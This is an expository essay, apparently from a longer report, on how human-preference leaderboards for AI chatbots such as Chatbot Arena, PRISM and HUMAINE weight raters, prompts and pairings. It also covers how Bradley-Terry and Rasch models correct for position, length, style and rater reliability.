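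Differences between countries may be larger. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 models, many of them now outdated. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and participants scored the answers on a slider. The researchers converted these scores into pairwise wins. Meta's Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa, and Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower in the United States. These are the largest shifts among many models and regions, so chance probably exaggerates them. With random samples of 100 people, noise alone made the top ten models hard to separate.

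OpenAI's GPT models did much worse in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena, and some small open models did much better. PRISM's raters were more varied, but their conversations were also different, because Kirk and colleagues steered two-thirds of the conversations towards personal values or controversial subjects. They also told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, which removed most of the advantage of longer answers. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference in results came from who the raters were.

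Kirk and colleagues found that participants' preferences differed even when their prompts were identical, as when seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists.

Recruited samples have a selection problem of their own, because everyone in them signed up to do online studies for money. Weighting by age can't make these raters resemble people of the same age who would never sign up. HUMAINE also leaves out education, gender and income, all of which could affect how someone uses a chatbot.

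### Topics, difficulty and repeated prompts

Suppose A beats B in 70% of votes on coding prompts and 45% of votes on everything else. If coding makes up a fifth of the prompts, the models tie. If it makes up half, A wins 57.5% of votes, a lead of about 53 Elo points. The analyst can reweight prompts the same way she reweights raters, but she has no census of prompts to take the weights from, so she has to decide what the score should describe. For a law office, she might give most of the weight to drafting and legal research and none to film recommendations.

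The choices of raters and prompts are connected because different people ask about different things. In PRISM, older participants asked more about elections and travel than younger ones did. In HUMAINE, 71.5% of conversations sought information and only 2.4% sought technical help, so a model whose main strength is programming would gain little there, whatever the raters' ages.

Publishing a separate leaderboard for each kind of prompt avoids having to choose one set of weights. Arena does this for several languages and for categories such as coding. However, a category with a tenth of the votes has confidence intervals about three times as wide as those of the full ranking, and opening a category may change who votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that the share of prompts in Chinese was 5 to 7% in 2023 and 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced its Chinese leaderboard. The share fell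 back to 6.2% by January 2025.

Professionals and the public can also ask different questions within the same category. Scale AI found that doctors ask about clinical treatment and patient care, while other people's medical questions are about fitness and diagnosing themselves. Legal and medical professionals' questions in their own fields are also much more likely to be difficult than other people's. A hospital that consulted a public site's medical ranking would therefore mostly learn which model patients like.

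Arena users often submit the same prompts. Among 197,217 single-question conversations that Cohere received from Arena between November 2024 and April 2025, removing duplicates and near-duplicates eliminated an average of 20% of each month's conversations, and 26.5% in March. If models A and B are otherwise equal but only A can solve a popular puzzle, such as counting the letter r in "strawberry", A gains 17 points when 5% of the votes between them concern that puzzle. Deleting the repeats is reasonable if people type the puzzle only to test chatbots, but if thousands of people need the same tax question answered, the score should count the repeats.

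Reweighting can't supply prompts that the site doesn't accept. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a limit of 12,000 characters per prompt on Chatbot Arena, which excluded requests to summarise a long contract.

### Votes that nobody casts

Most conversations on Arena end without a vote. If people left without voting for reasons unrelated to the answers, such as a phone call, the missing votes would only make the scores less precise. If they left more often on certain topics, those topics would be underrepresented in the votes, and reweighting by topic could correct this.

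The serious case is when the decision to vote depends on which answer the person prefers. Suppose a share r₁ of the people who prefer A's answer cast a vote, and a share r₂ of those who prefer B's. The observed odds are then the true odds multiplied by r₁/r₂, so A's lead is wrong by

400 · log₁₀(r₁ / r₂)

points. If 12% of A's supporters vote and 10% of B's do, A gains 32 points, however many votes the site collects. This could happen if B's answers end with a satisfying solution that sends people back to their work, while A's keep them chatting until they notice the voting buttons.

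People might instead leave whenever they see a bad answer, whichever model wrote it. Suppose A writes a bad answer 10% of the time and B 20% of the time, and they are otherwise equal. A should lead by 35 rating points. If half of the people who see a bad answer leave without voting, the lead drops to 20, because more of the missing votes would have gone against B than against A. This makes the weaker model look better than it is but doesn't change the order.

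Technical failures also remove votes selectively. PRISM dropped any answer that took longer than 30 seconds, which spared participants long waits. But a model that is slow on hard prompts would then go unrated on some of them.

An operator can look for the problem by recording every battle, including the unfinished ones, and comparing how often different pairs, topics and languages lead to a vote. It can then give more weight to votes from the kinds of conversation that people usually abandon. This doesn't correct for the unrecorded preferences of people who left. If 12% of battles end in a vote and model A wins 55% of those, A's true share across all battles could in principle be anywhere from 7 to 95%. To narrow the range, the operator could offer a random sample of visitors a small payment to finish, and compare their votes with the rest. HUMAINE's paid raters had to choose before completing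 the task, which avoids most of the problem, but they took part for £9 an hour rather than because they wanted an answer.

### How pairings change the scores

If every voter had the same tastes and the Bradley-Terry formula were true, it wouldn't matter much which models met, as long as a chain of comparisons connected them. When tastes differ, it can decide who comes first. Suppose half the voters love model A's chatty manner and half dislike it, while everyone agrees about B and C:

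| Voters | Choose A over B | Choose A over C | Choose B over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half who like A's manner | 94% | 98% | 80% |
| Half who dislike it | 11% | 33% | 80% |
| Everyone | 53% | 66% | 80% |

The formula holds exactly within each half, but not for everyone together. A's 18-point lead over B and B's 241-point lead over C imply that A leads C by 259 points, while the direct votes give 114. The fit has to compromise, and the compromise depends on how many votes each pair receives:

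| Votes on A and B | Votes on A and C | Votes on B and C | Fitted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | A leads B by 13 points |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | B leads A by 22 points |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | B leads A by 97 points |

The raters' tastes are the same in every row. A is the kind of divisive specimen Thurstone warned about, doing fairly well against strong opponents and poorly against weak ones. The middle row also illustrates a criticism that Khalaf and colleagues make of the Bradley-Terry model. A majority prefers A to B and a majority prefers A to C, yet A doesn't come first even when all pairs are compared equally often.

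Chiang and colleagues weight the comparisons so that all pairs count equally. This gives the result in the middle row whatever the schedule, but the score still depends on which models are on the list. If C's developer listed ten near-copies of C and every pair met equally often, A and B would each face C's family ten times as often as they face each other, and B's lead would again be 97 points. A developer can thus unintentionally change the order of two rivals by releasing many similar models.

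### Unequal sampling

Arena doesn't show all models equally often. *The Leaderboard Illusion* calculated the share of each day's battles that included a given model, then took the highest figure for each developer between January and March 2025. This was 34% each for Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for the small developer Reka.

These figures probably exaggerate the difference. They come from about 5,800 battles, or some 65 a day if the researchers collected them evenly, so daily shares would vary a lot by chance, and the maximum comes from the luckiest day. A developer with many models also has more chances of a high maximum. Still, it is hard to attribute a tenfold difference to chance, and Arena replied that it does show the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience. It added that the largest laboratories often have several of the best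 models.

Arena objected that *The Leaderboard Illusion* put open models' share of battles at only 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. A later version of the paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, or 38.6% together, so most of the disagreement was about which models to count as open.

Unequal sampling makes some scores more precise than others, and it can also bias them, depending on how the votes are weighted. According to its April 2026 policy, Arena usually gives each public model the same chance of appearing, with adjustments such as extra battles for new and leading models. Arena also says that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever those chances are. That is right for large samples if "unbiased" means matching the scores that would result if every pair met equally often. Every pair must also have some chance of meeting, because there are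 no votes to reweight for pairs that never meet.

### Models that leave the site

Arena can no longer compare many pairs of models because it has retired one of the two. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined 243 public models and found that Arena had cut 205 of them to almost no battles without announcing it, while its code listed only 47 as retired. The cuts affected about 88% of open models and 80% of proprietary ones.

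Retiring a model distorts scores when the prompts change afterwards. Singh and colleagues showed this in the same work by simulating four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but 20% on the second. The first task dominated the first thousand battles, and the second gradually took over in the next thousand. Removing D halfway changed the whole ranking, moving A and D down and B and C up.

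Comparing B and D is enough to show the cause. Suppose 90% of the early prompts are of the first kind and 90% of the later ones are of the second. B wins 83% of the early votes, a lead of 275 points, and would win only 27% of the later ones. If D stays throughout, B wins 55% overall and leads by 35 points. If D leaves halfway, it stays 275 points behind, because it leaves before most of the prompts it is good at arrive. B's early wins over D still count, and they also raise B above models that never met D.

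Weighting by prompt might fix this, though weighting by pairing can't. A tenth of D's early votes are on the second task, and the analyst could count those more heavily, but this would make the confidence interval much wider. Alternatively, Arena could keep a few old models in occasional battles so that later votes still connect them to new ones.

Singh and colleagues chose the win rates in their simulation to make the mechanism clear, so the simulation doesn't show how much retirement distorts Arena's actual scores. Chen, Zheng and Zhu followed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that stayed unchanged between May 2023 and August 2024. Somewhat reassuringly, in 2024, when voters cast most of these votes, the stronger model's average share of the votes with a winner showed no trend, even though the prompts were changing. However, the gap could have widened for some pairs and narrowed for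 others.

Voters did reject both answers more often. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time, as far as internet addresses can identify them, and the increase remained after Chen and colleagues controlled for language, topic and difficulty. They think voters raised their standards as they got used to better models.

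Like severe raters, these harsher voters shrink the gaps between models if a vote rejecting both models counts as half a win for each. If the stronger model wins 75% of the remaining votes, the rise in rejections from 15.5% to 23.3% of votes cuts its lead from 157 points to 140. A model that Arena retired in 2023 would keep that year's wider gaps.

Arena's policy allows it to retire a model that is no longer available, that has a newer version, or that models from several developers beat on both price and score. After the criticism, it promised to mark retired models clearly, and LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* records them in a public list from June 2025. The list shows which scores may be out of date but doesn't update them. Singh and colleagues propose retiring the lowest 30% within each licence type, which would treat open and proprietary models alike. Their proposal wouldn't help with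 the problem of changing prompts, since a model near the bottom on today's prompts might do well on next year's.

### Choosing pairs to save votes

Drawing pairs at random wastes votes on matches with an obvious winner. Under *active sampling*, the operator uses the votes so far to choose pairs that will teach it the most. Chiang and colleagues proposed drawing each pair with a probability proportional to

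√(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1))

where n is the number of votes on the pair and v is how much the estimate of its win rate varies per vote. The expression is the amount by which one more vote would narrow the confidence interval. If two pairs have the same v, one with 100 votes comes up about eight times as often as one with 400.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* found no sign that Arena was using this rule and recommends that it do so. The rule would give more battles to models that have few, whereas Arena's practice of favouring leading models gives more to models that may already have plenty. But visitors looking for good answers would then see more weak or obscure models, and some visitors might not return.

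Active sampling also has statistical drawbacks. It produces the kind of unequal schedule that changed the order of A and B above, so the fit needs weights, and weighting cancels some of the savings in votes. In the last row of that table, the 2,100 votes are worth only about 750 after weighting. Early luck can also affect the ranking, because a rule that selects close matches will pair a new model with weak opponents if it happens to lose its first few battles badly. A model with A's divisive manner does relatively badly against those opponents.

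HUMAINE used a related method that favoured the matches with the least certain results, and ran it separately for each of its 22 groups. Young and old raters therefore judged somewhat different sets of pairs. Unless the statistical fit corrects for that, part of the difference between their rankings could come from which pairs they were given, though this effect is probably too small to move a model from first place to tenth.

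### Whose preferences a single ranking should represent

All of these weights depend on whom the ranking is meant to represent, which statistics can't determine. It could be the site's users, a country's adults, everyone who uses chatbots, or one company's staff. Counting every vote equally also means choosing a target, and it favours the people who vote most.

Kirk and colleagues tested what happens when one group chooses a model for another. They repeatedly drew sets of raters from PRISM, took the model each set rated highest, and checked how other people had rated it. Models chosen by sets made up only of American men tended to suit the US sample as a whole less well than models chosen by mixed sets of the same size. Models chosen by sets of 100 white Americans did slightly better for the whole sample than those chosen by representative sets, but worse for people who weren't white.

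No single model came close to suiting everyone. When the most popular model among the US participants appeared with three others, it was their favourite only 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

Khalaf and colleagues conclude that a leaderboard should name a set of good models instead of ranking them all. Their method assigns each model a probability, as if a new user would be given one at random, and chooses the probabilities that produce the best result for the worst-served group. In the example with the chatty model, if only A is offered, the half who dislike it would choose it over B just 11% of the time. If only B is offered, the half who like A would choose B over A just 6% of the time. A mix of 53% A and 47% B wins at least 29% of the time in either half, whichever model it faces. When applied to Arena's votes by language, the method selected four models (Gemini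 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4), while the version that ignores groups selected only Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A set like this is useful to a company deciding which models to offer its customers. Someone choosing for herself doesn't need a random draw, and if she knows she likes A's manner, she should pick A. Separate rankings serve her better, and Petrova and colleagues likewise argue for asking "best for what and for whom?" But 22 separate rankings from the same votes would each have intervals nearly five times as wide as a single ranking's, and with so many rankings, some model will top one by luck. Borrowing information across groups, as HUMAINE's model does, reduces both problems.

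Age and language also predict an individual's preferences only roughly. Two 60-year-olds may disagree more about a chatbot's tone than the average 60-year-old and the average 25-year-old do. People usually know what they want a model for, so rankings by task may help more of them than rankings by demographic group. A public library that can afford only one chatbot still has to combine its members' preferences, but it can weight them by its members' ages and the questions they ask.

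## Correcting for raters and presentation in the model

Weighting votes by raters' age or language changes how much each vote counts, but not how people vote. If raters of every age favour longer answers, weighting by age will not remove that bias from the ranking. An analyst can instead add terms for such biases to the Bradley-Terry formula and estimate their size along with the AI models' strengths.

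The starting point is the strength difference alone:

ln( P / (1 − P) ) = sᵢ − sⱼ

Software treats this as a logistic regression on a table with a row for each vote and a column for each model. A model's column holds 1 if its answer was shown first, −1 if it was shown second and 0 if the model wasn't in that comparison. Most corrections add a column to this table. The regression can measure a rater habit reliably only if the new column varies between comparisons of the same two models, so a correction depends heavily on how the operator collected the votes.

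### Which answer came first

Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver added a term for the order of presentation in 1977. In log-odds, the chance that the first output i beats the second output j becomes

ln( P / (1 − P) ) = sᵢ − sⱼ + γ

where γ is the position effect. Suppose A beats B 83.2% of the time when A's answer comes first and 64.5% when it comes second. In log-odds, these are 1.6 and 0.6. One is the strength difference plus γ and the other is the difference minus γ, so the difference is 1.1, or 191 points, and γ is 0.5.

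If A always came first, its votes against B would give only the total of 1.6. The fit might still estimate γ from other pairings. When A comes first against B, B first against C, and A first against C, the first two log-odds add up to the third plus γ. But this works only if strengths add up exactly along a chain; otherwise, the fit counts the mismatch as a position effect. Showing each pair in both orders avoids the problem.

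Arena has used a position term since May 2026. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* explains that from March the site turned 10% of its direct chats, in which a user talks to a single model, into battles between two randomly drawn models. Votes in these battles favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each effect to its text, vision, search and document rankings, but the entry doesn't give their sizes.

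Arena can measure the organisation effect because it draws the models at random. The same Google model sometimes continues a conversation that another Google model began, and sometimes one that a rival's model began. It is less clear whether the effect is an error. An answer may win because it matches the tone of the earlier turns, which is weak evidence of its quality. But someone already chatting with a Google model may have chosen it because she likes Google's models, and if so, the term removes part of a real preference.

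A single γ corrects only for the average position bias. Katoch and colleagues estimated an average of −0.165, in favour of the second answer, with a standard deviation of 0.337 across judges. If the judges' biases are normally distributed, about three in ten favour the first answer, and the shared term corrects their votes in the wrong direction. The painting experts in Zhao and colleagues' study also differed widely in how often they chose the first painting. In a small panel, each rater therefore needs her own position term, which the model can estimate if she judges enough pairs in random order.

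### How well each rater tells the models apart

Some raters tell good answers from bad ones more reliably than others. In Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, the adjustment is a *sensitivity* θᵣ for each rater, which multiplies the strength difference:

ln( P / (1 − P) ) = θᵣ (sᵢ − sⱼ)

A rater with a sensitivity of 0 votes at random, and one with a negative sensitivity tends to prefer the weaker model.

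Aczel and colleagues instead give each rater an attention rate, the share of her votes she casts attentively, and treat the rest as coin flips. *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) had already proposed a similar model, Crowd-BT, in which a rater reports the true preference with probability h and its opposite with probability 1 − h. The two formulas are the same if the attention rate is 2h − 1, except that Crowd-BT also allows this value to be negative, for raters who are usually wrong.

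Multiplying the difference and mixing in coin flips describe different kinds of rater. Take someone who picks the favourite 70% of the time in pairs where a careful rater would pick it 90% of the time. This fits an attention rate of 0.5 or a sensitivity of 0.39, but the two predict different behaviour on other pairs:

| Careful rater picks the favourite | With an attention rate of 0.5 | With a sensitivity of 0.39 |
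|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55.0% | 53.9% |
| 90% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 99% | 74.5% | 85.5% |

A rater who sometimes clicks without looking will get some obvious comparisons wrong, while one who reads everything but misses fine distinctions will err mostly on close ones. An analyst needs votes on lopsided pairs to tell these raters apart, but a leaderboard that favours close matches collects few such votes.

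### Fitting the rater terms

The difficulty in fitting these models is that the analyst needs the strengths to judge the raters and the raters' reliability to estimate the strengths. Aczel and colleagues alternate between the two:

1. Start with a guess for every strength and attention rate.
2. For each vote, calculate the probability that the rater was paying attention, given how surprising her choice was.
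3. Set her new attention rate to the average of these probabilities.
4. Re-estimate the strengths, counting each vote in proportion to its probability.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers settle.

Suppose the rater above starts with an attention rate of 0.8. If she picks a 90% favourite, the probability that she was paying attention is

0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.88

If she picks the underdog, the probability that she was paying attention is 0.44. She picks the favourite seven times out of ten, so the average probability is 0.75. With the strengths held fixed, further rounds lower her attention rate to 0.5. Her votes for the favourite then count as 0.64 of a vote and her votes for the underdog as 0.17. Aczel and colleagues also include prior assumptions about the strengths and attention rates, which keep a rater with three votes from getting an extreme value. Each round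 improves the fit or leaves it unchanged, but the procedure may settle on a solution that isn't the best.

Crowd-BT also alternates, updating the strengths with the raters' reliability held fixed and then the reliability with the strengths held fixed. It starts by treating every rater as perfectly reliable. To keep the strengths finite, it gives every item one win and one loss against an imaginary opponent. By contrast, am-ELO updates the strengths and sensitivities together in small steps. A rater's sensitivity rises if she picks the higher-scored model more often than the current fit predicts, and falls if she picks it less often.

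In am-ELO, doubling every strength and halving every sensitivity gives the same predictions, so the analyst has to fix the scale. Reversing the sign of every strength and every sensitivity also leaves the predictions unchanged, but it turns the ranking upside down. Liu and colleagues make the sensitivities add up to 1, which amounts to assuming that most raters are right. Without this rule, two of five random starts ranked the models in one order and the other three in the opposite order.

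Chen and colleagues tested what happens when that assumption fails. They simulated 4,000 comparisons of 100 items by 100 raters and counted how many pairs of items each method put in the right order:

| Average chance that a rater is right | Ordinary fit | Crowd-BT | Crowd-BT starting from golden questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 88.2% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| 67% | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 50% | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
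| 33% | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |

When most raters were wrong, Crowd-BT treated them as reliable and produced an almost perfectly reversed ranking. Starting the fit from each rater's results on five golden questions fixed this by identifying the reliable raters. The good result at 50% involved some luck, because when raters are right half the time on average, their comparisons don't favor the correct ranking over its reverse.

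### How much the rater terms help

The gains on real data are mostly small:

| Method and data | Measure | Ordinary fit | With rater terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd-BT, reading difficulty of documents | Pairs in the right order | 68.2% | 69.8% |
| am-ELO, Arena votes from 2023 | Accuracy of predicted votes (AUC) | 0.750 | 0.758 |
| Aczel and colleagues, HUMAINE | Resamples with the right top model | 97.4% | 98.5% |
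| Aczel and colleagues, compressed images, all raters | Resamples with the right top model | 75.3% | 99.3% |
| Aczel and colleagues, compressed images, screened raters | Resamples with the right top model | 98.9% | 99.9% |

Chen and colleagues had 624 people judge which of two texts was harder to read, in 12,728 comparisons of 491 documents with known reading levels. Crowd-BT improved on the ordinary fit by 1.6 percentage points. By its estimates, about half the raters were perfect, which left little to correct. Chen and colleagues then used the estimates to choose the next pair and the rater to ask, and reached 90% of the best accuracy with 3% of the comparisons. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing would put half the pairs in the right order.

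The measure for am-ELO is AUC, the chance that the fit gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen win than to a randomly chosen loss. AUC rose by 0.008, barely more than the reported uncertainty of about 0.007 on each AUC figure. am-ELO did better in simulations where Liu and colleagues corrupted the votes of up to half the raters. It cut the resulting inconsistency in the rankings to about 30% of its level under the ordinary fit and gave nearly all the corrupted raters a negative sensitivity.

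The Arena test also shows why these methods suit paid raters better than public voters. Someone who votes only three times provides almost no data for assessing her as a rater. Liu and colleagues started with 33,000 conversations from 13,000 internet addresses and kept only people with at least 50 votes, which left 42 people and 4,321 votes.

The large gain in the table, from 75.3% to 99.3%, comes from judgments of compressed images. Aczel and colleagues repeatedly resampled the raters and measured how often the fit put the same method first as the official ranking of an image compression contest. The rank correlation with that official ranking rose only from 0.9205 to 0.9211. A change of winner can leave the correlation almost the same, because swapping first and second place among 28 methods reverses only one of 378 pairs. The rater terms therefore helped identify the winner but did little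 for the rest of the ranking.

Screening did about as well, with the ordinary fit giving the right winner 98.9% of the time when the sample included only raters who had passed tests of their colour vision, contrast sensitivity and display. Two of the three authors, Aczel and Theis, worked at Mabyduck, whose services include this kind of ranking and rater evaluation. Mabyduck also paid for the image study, where their method helped most. The paper discloses both facts. Their method also helped on another set of image judgments, where the top item in a resample matched the top item in the full data 77.1% of the time, up from 57.3%. On the four remaining datasets, the ordinary fit already gave the right winner at least 97% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

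### Unusual taste can look like carelessness

These methods estimate a rater's reliability from how well her votes fit the overall ranking. Suppose all raters are equally careful, but 70% choose A over B three times out of four and the other 30% choose B three times out of four. A wins 60% of all votes, a lead of 70 points. Aczel and colleagues' model would give the minority an attention rate near zero, effectively discarding their votes. Crowd-BT would treat the minority as reporting the opposite of what they see and count their votes for B as evidence for A. In both cases A's lead grows to at least 191 points.

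Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their sensitivity parameter mainly measures how well raters discriminate and how much they agree with others. They also suggest that a platform could warn or exclude raters with low sensitivity and reward raters in proportion to their sensitivity. For matters of taste, that would be another penalty for disagreement and would encourage raters to guess what the majority likes.

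The opposite mistake is to trust a rater who follows a shortcut. Suppose the higher-ranked model writes the longer answer in 75% of pairs. A rater who always picks the longer answer then chooses the higher-ranked model 75% of the time, while a careful rater judging models 70 points apart does so only 60% of the time. The fit would give more influence to the rater who picks by length, increasing the effect that length already had on the ranking.

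An analyst can use evidence that doesn't depend on the majority to help separate unusual taste from carelessness. A careful rater with unusual taste should pass factual golden questions and usually repeat her choice when she sees a pair again, and her earlier votes should predict her later ones. Since September 2025, Arena has filtered out votes from users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns" on the grounds that those votes are arbitrary. Its changelog doesn't describe the test, so readers can't tell whether it would also remove votes from raters with consistent but unusual taste.

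### How a style term can reverse two models

A style term adds c(xᵢ − xⱼ) to the log-odds, where x measures some feature of each answer and c is what that feature is worth to raters. Suppose 10,000 voters compare A and B, and A usually writes more:

| Longer answer | Votes | Votes for A | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 8,000 | 4,800 | 60% |
| B's | 2,000 | 700 | 35% |
| Total | 10,000 | 5,500 | 55% |

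An ordinary fit puts A ahead by 35 points. Length can be included by setting the difference in x to 1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when B's is. A's log-odds are 0.405 in the 8,000 votes where its answer is longer and −0.619 in the other 2,000. As with position, the strength difference is half the sum of these two values, and c is half the gap between them. The strength difference is −0.107, so B leads by 19 points after correcting for length, and being the longer answer adds 89 points.

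The adjustment makes the estimate less precise, because only the 2,000 votes where B's answer was longer show how A does when it writes less. B's lead has a margin of error of about 9 points. If A had written more in 98% of the comparisons instead of 80%, with the same two win rates, the margin would be about 25 points and the reversal could easily be due to chance.

### Arena's style adjustment

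The group that ran Chatbot Arena published its method in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It covers length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature, the fit uses

(featureᵢ − featureⱼ) / (featureᵢ + featureⱼ)

rescaled so that the sizes of the effects can be compared. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 gives 0.33 before rescaling, while 520 against 500 gives only 0.02.

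Length mattered much more than formatting. When LMSYS included formatting but not length in the fit, an increase of one standard deviation was worth 19 points for lists, 10 for bold text and 8 for headers. When it added length, each of these fell to about 5 points or less, while length was worth 43. Most of the apparent preference for formatting was therefore associated with longer answers.

The adjustment moved some models a long way. Several models can share a rank, because the leaderboard separated them only when their confidence intervals did:

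| Model | Unadjusted rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Before the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many users considered much better. On the harder prompts, the adjustment moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from second place into a tie for first and dropped GPT-4o-mini from fourth to eleventh. These changes match users' reports, but LMSYS did not test the adjusted ranking against an independent measure of quality.

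Arena's text leaderboard now shows the adjusted ranking by default. LLM Reference, a site that tracks leaderboards, labels the version of 28 October 2026 "style control, default view". Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without the adjustment. In August 2025 it made the unadjusted version the default for search, after noticing that style had different effects there. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* also includes style control in its method.

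Any feature without a control still counts towards a model's strength. Developers who know that length and lists no longer help have reason to try warmth or enthusiasm instead. Arena later added a similar control for sentiment after noticing that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive, but controls will usually lag behind what developers try.

### When length carries quality

The main objection to style control is that it can remove real differences in quality from the rankings. A model that works through a maths problem step by step writes more and is more likely to get the right answer. Voters may choose its answer because it is right, but the fit attributes the win to length because longer answers tend to win. LMSYS raises this example itself and concedes that what counts as a distortion is "to some extent up to our interpretation".

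The 10,000 votes on A and B fit two explanations. Voters may reward length for its own sake, in which case B is the better model and the adjustment is right. Or each model's answers may be longer when they contain more substance, and voters may be rewarding the substance. In that case A is better because its answers have more substance more often, and the adjustment removes the reason for its lead. Both explanations produce the same table. The adjustment for length uses the same calculation as the one for position, but an operator can randomise which answer comes first, while the length of an answer depends on the model.

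The adjustment is milder than the objection suggests. The coefficient c is the same for every model, so the fit removes only the typical value of extra length, and a model whose long answers are more useful than most keeps the surplus in its score. But that typical value may include useful content, and the models with the longest answers lose the most when the fit removes it.

A better method is to change the length of answers deliberately and see how votes respond. LMSYS planned randomised trials of this kind. The legal experiment described earlier came close, but rewriting an answer to make it longer probably changed its content as well. Formatting is easier to test, because software can remove bold and header formatting from a randomly chosen half of the answers without changing a word.

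Until such trials exist, the adjusted score is best read as a prediction of how two models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting. That prediction is useful to a company that plans to keep its chatbot's answers under 100 words. For someone who will use the models without changing how they answer, the unadjusted score is a better guide to which one she is likely to prefer, and the gap between the two scores helps explain why.

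### Raters who favour particular models

Style terms give a feature the same weight for every rater. The affinity term λᵢᵣ − λⱼᵣ lets rater r favour model i for reasons of her own. An analyst can estimate only the sum of a model's strength and her liking for it from her votes alone, and needs other raters' votes on the same models to separate the two.

Suppose one rater's votes put A ahead of B by 1.0 log-odds, and another's put it ahead by 0.2. If the analyst assumes that the two raters' personal likings average out to zero, A's strength is 0.6 higher than B's, or 104 points. The first rater's liking adds 69 points to that lead, and the second's subtracts 69. The estimated strength describes the average of these two raters, and a different pair could give a different result, so the analyst still has to decide whom the ranking should represent.

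Estimating each rater's preference for each model separately takes far too many parameters. With 427 models and 1,000 raters, there would be 427,000. Analysts therefore share terms within groups, such as all models from one company or all raters of one age, or pull the terms towards zero unless the evidence for them is strong.

Katoch and colleagues use a single affinity term that applies when the judge and the model come from the same company. They fitted it, along with terms for position and length, to MT-Bench, the set of conversations judged by GPT-4. One standard deviation of extra length raised a response's log-odds of winning by 0.163, or 28 points (95% confidence interval 10 to 47 points). The corrected and uncorrected rankings had a rank correlation of 0.80, so they ordered about one pair of models in ten differently.

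Katoch and colleagues' estimate that GPT-4 favours its own family by 71 points is less secure. They describe the judgments as GPT-4's, and if GPT-4 was the only judge, the votes can't separate its bias towards OpenAI's models from those models' quality. The fit would still produce an estimate because it penalises large values, but the penalty would determine how much of the models' advantage was attributed to favouritism. The estimate has no confidence interval. They also report that models from the judge's own provider moved up the most after correction, although removing favouritism should move them down unless the other corrections outweigh it.

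The printed interval for the position estimate runs from −0.253 to +0.076, which includes zero, although Katoch and colleagues treat the effect as established. The plus sign is probably a misprint, because an interval centred on the estimate would end at about −0.077.

### Many-facet Rasch measurement

Katoch and colleagues also include grades, for which they use the *many-facet Rasch model*. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch modelled a test-taker's chance of answering a question correctly as depending on her ability minus the question's difficulty. The many-facet version adds the severity of whoever marks the answer. The log-odds that rater r gives model i's answer to prompt p a grade of k instead of k − 1 are

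θᵢ − δₚ − αᵣ − τₖ

where θᵢ is now the model's ability, δₚ the prompt's difficulty, αᵣ the rater's severity and τₖ the threshold for that grade. Each grade has its own threshold, so the step from 2 to 3 can be harder than the step from 3 to 4.

Take a simple pass or fail on one prompt, where ability minus difficulty and threshold is 1 for model A and 0.5 for model B. A strict rater with a severity of 1 and a lenient one with a severity of −0.5 would pass their answers this often:

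| | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 82% |
| Model B | 38% | 73% |

Suppose model A is better than model B, but a strict rater grades only A and a lenient rater grades only B. B will then look much better. If both raters grade both models, each scores A higher, and the fit can estimate how much stricter one rater is than the other. The correction therefore requires overlap in the models that raters grade, either directly or through a chain of other raters.

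Pairwise comparisons need no correction for rater severity or prompt difficulty, because both cancel when a rater compares two answers to the same prompt. The nearest equivalent to severity is a rater's threshold for calling a tie or rejecting both answers, which the analyst can estimate separately for each rater if the site offers those options.

Katoch and colleagues fit grades and comparisons together, using one ability score per model for both. Grades add information that comparisons lack, such as whether two answers were both bad, and the joint fit can rank models that appear in only one kind of data. In simulations with 30 models, it recovered the true order better than raw win rates or average grades in almost every setting. But an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit also improves on raw win rates when models face different opponents, so these simulations don't show how much the bias terms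 added.

### From AI judges to people

The same formulas and data requirements apply to human raters, who also need to see pairs in both orders and judge overlapping sets of comparisons. The effect sizes measured for AI judges don't apply to people. GPT-4's preference for the second answer isn't evidence of which answer a lawyer or a student would prefer, and human raters have no model family whose answers they might favour.

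Human raters' biases are also harder to estimate than an AI judge's. An analyst can show an AI judge the same pair in both orders thousands of times, but a person remembers the pair, gets tired and may raise her standards over the months, as Arena's voters apparently did. A fixed term for each rater doesn't capture these changes, so a vendor with long-serving raters might estimate the terms separately for each month.

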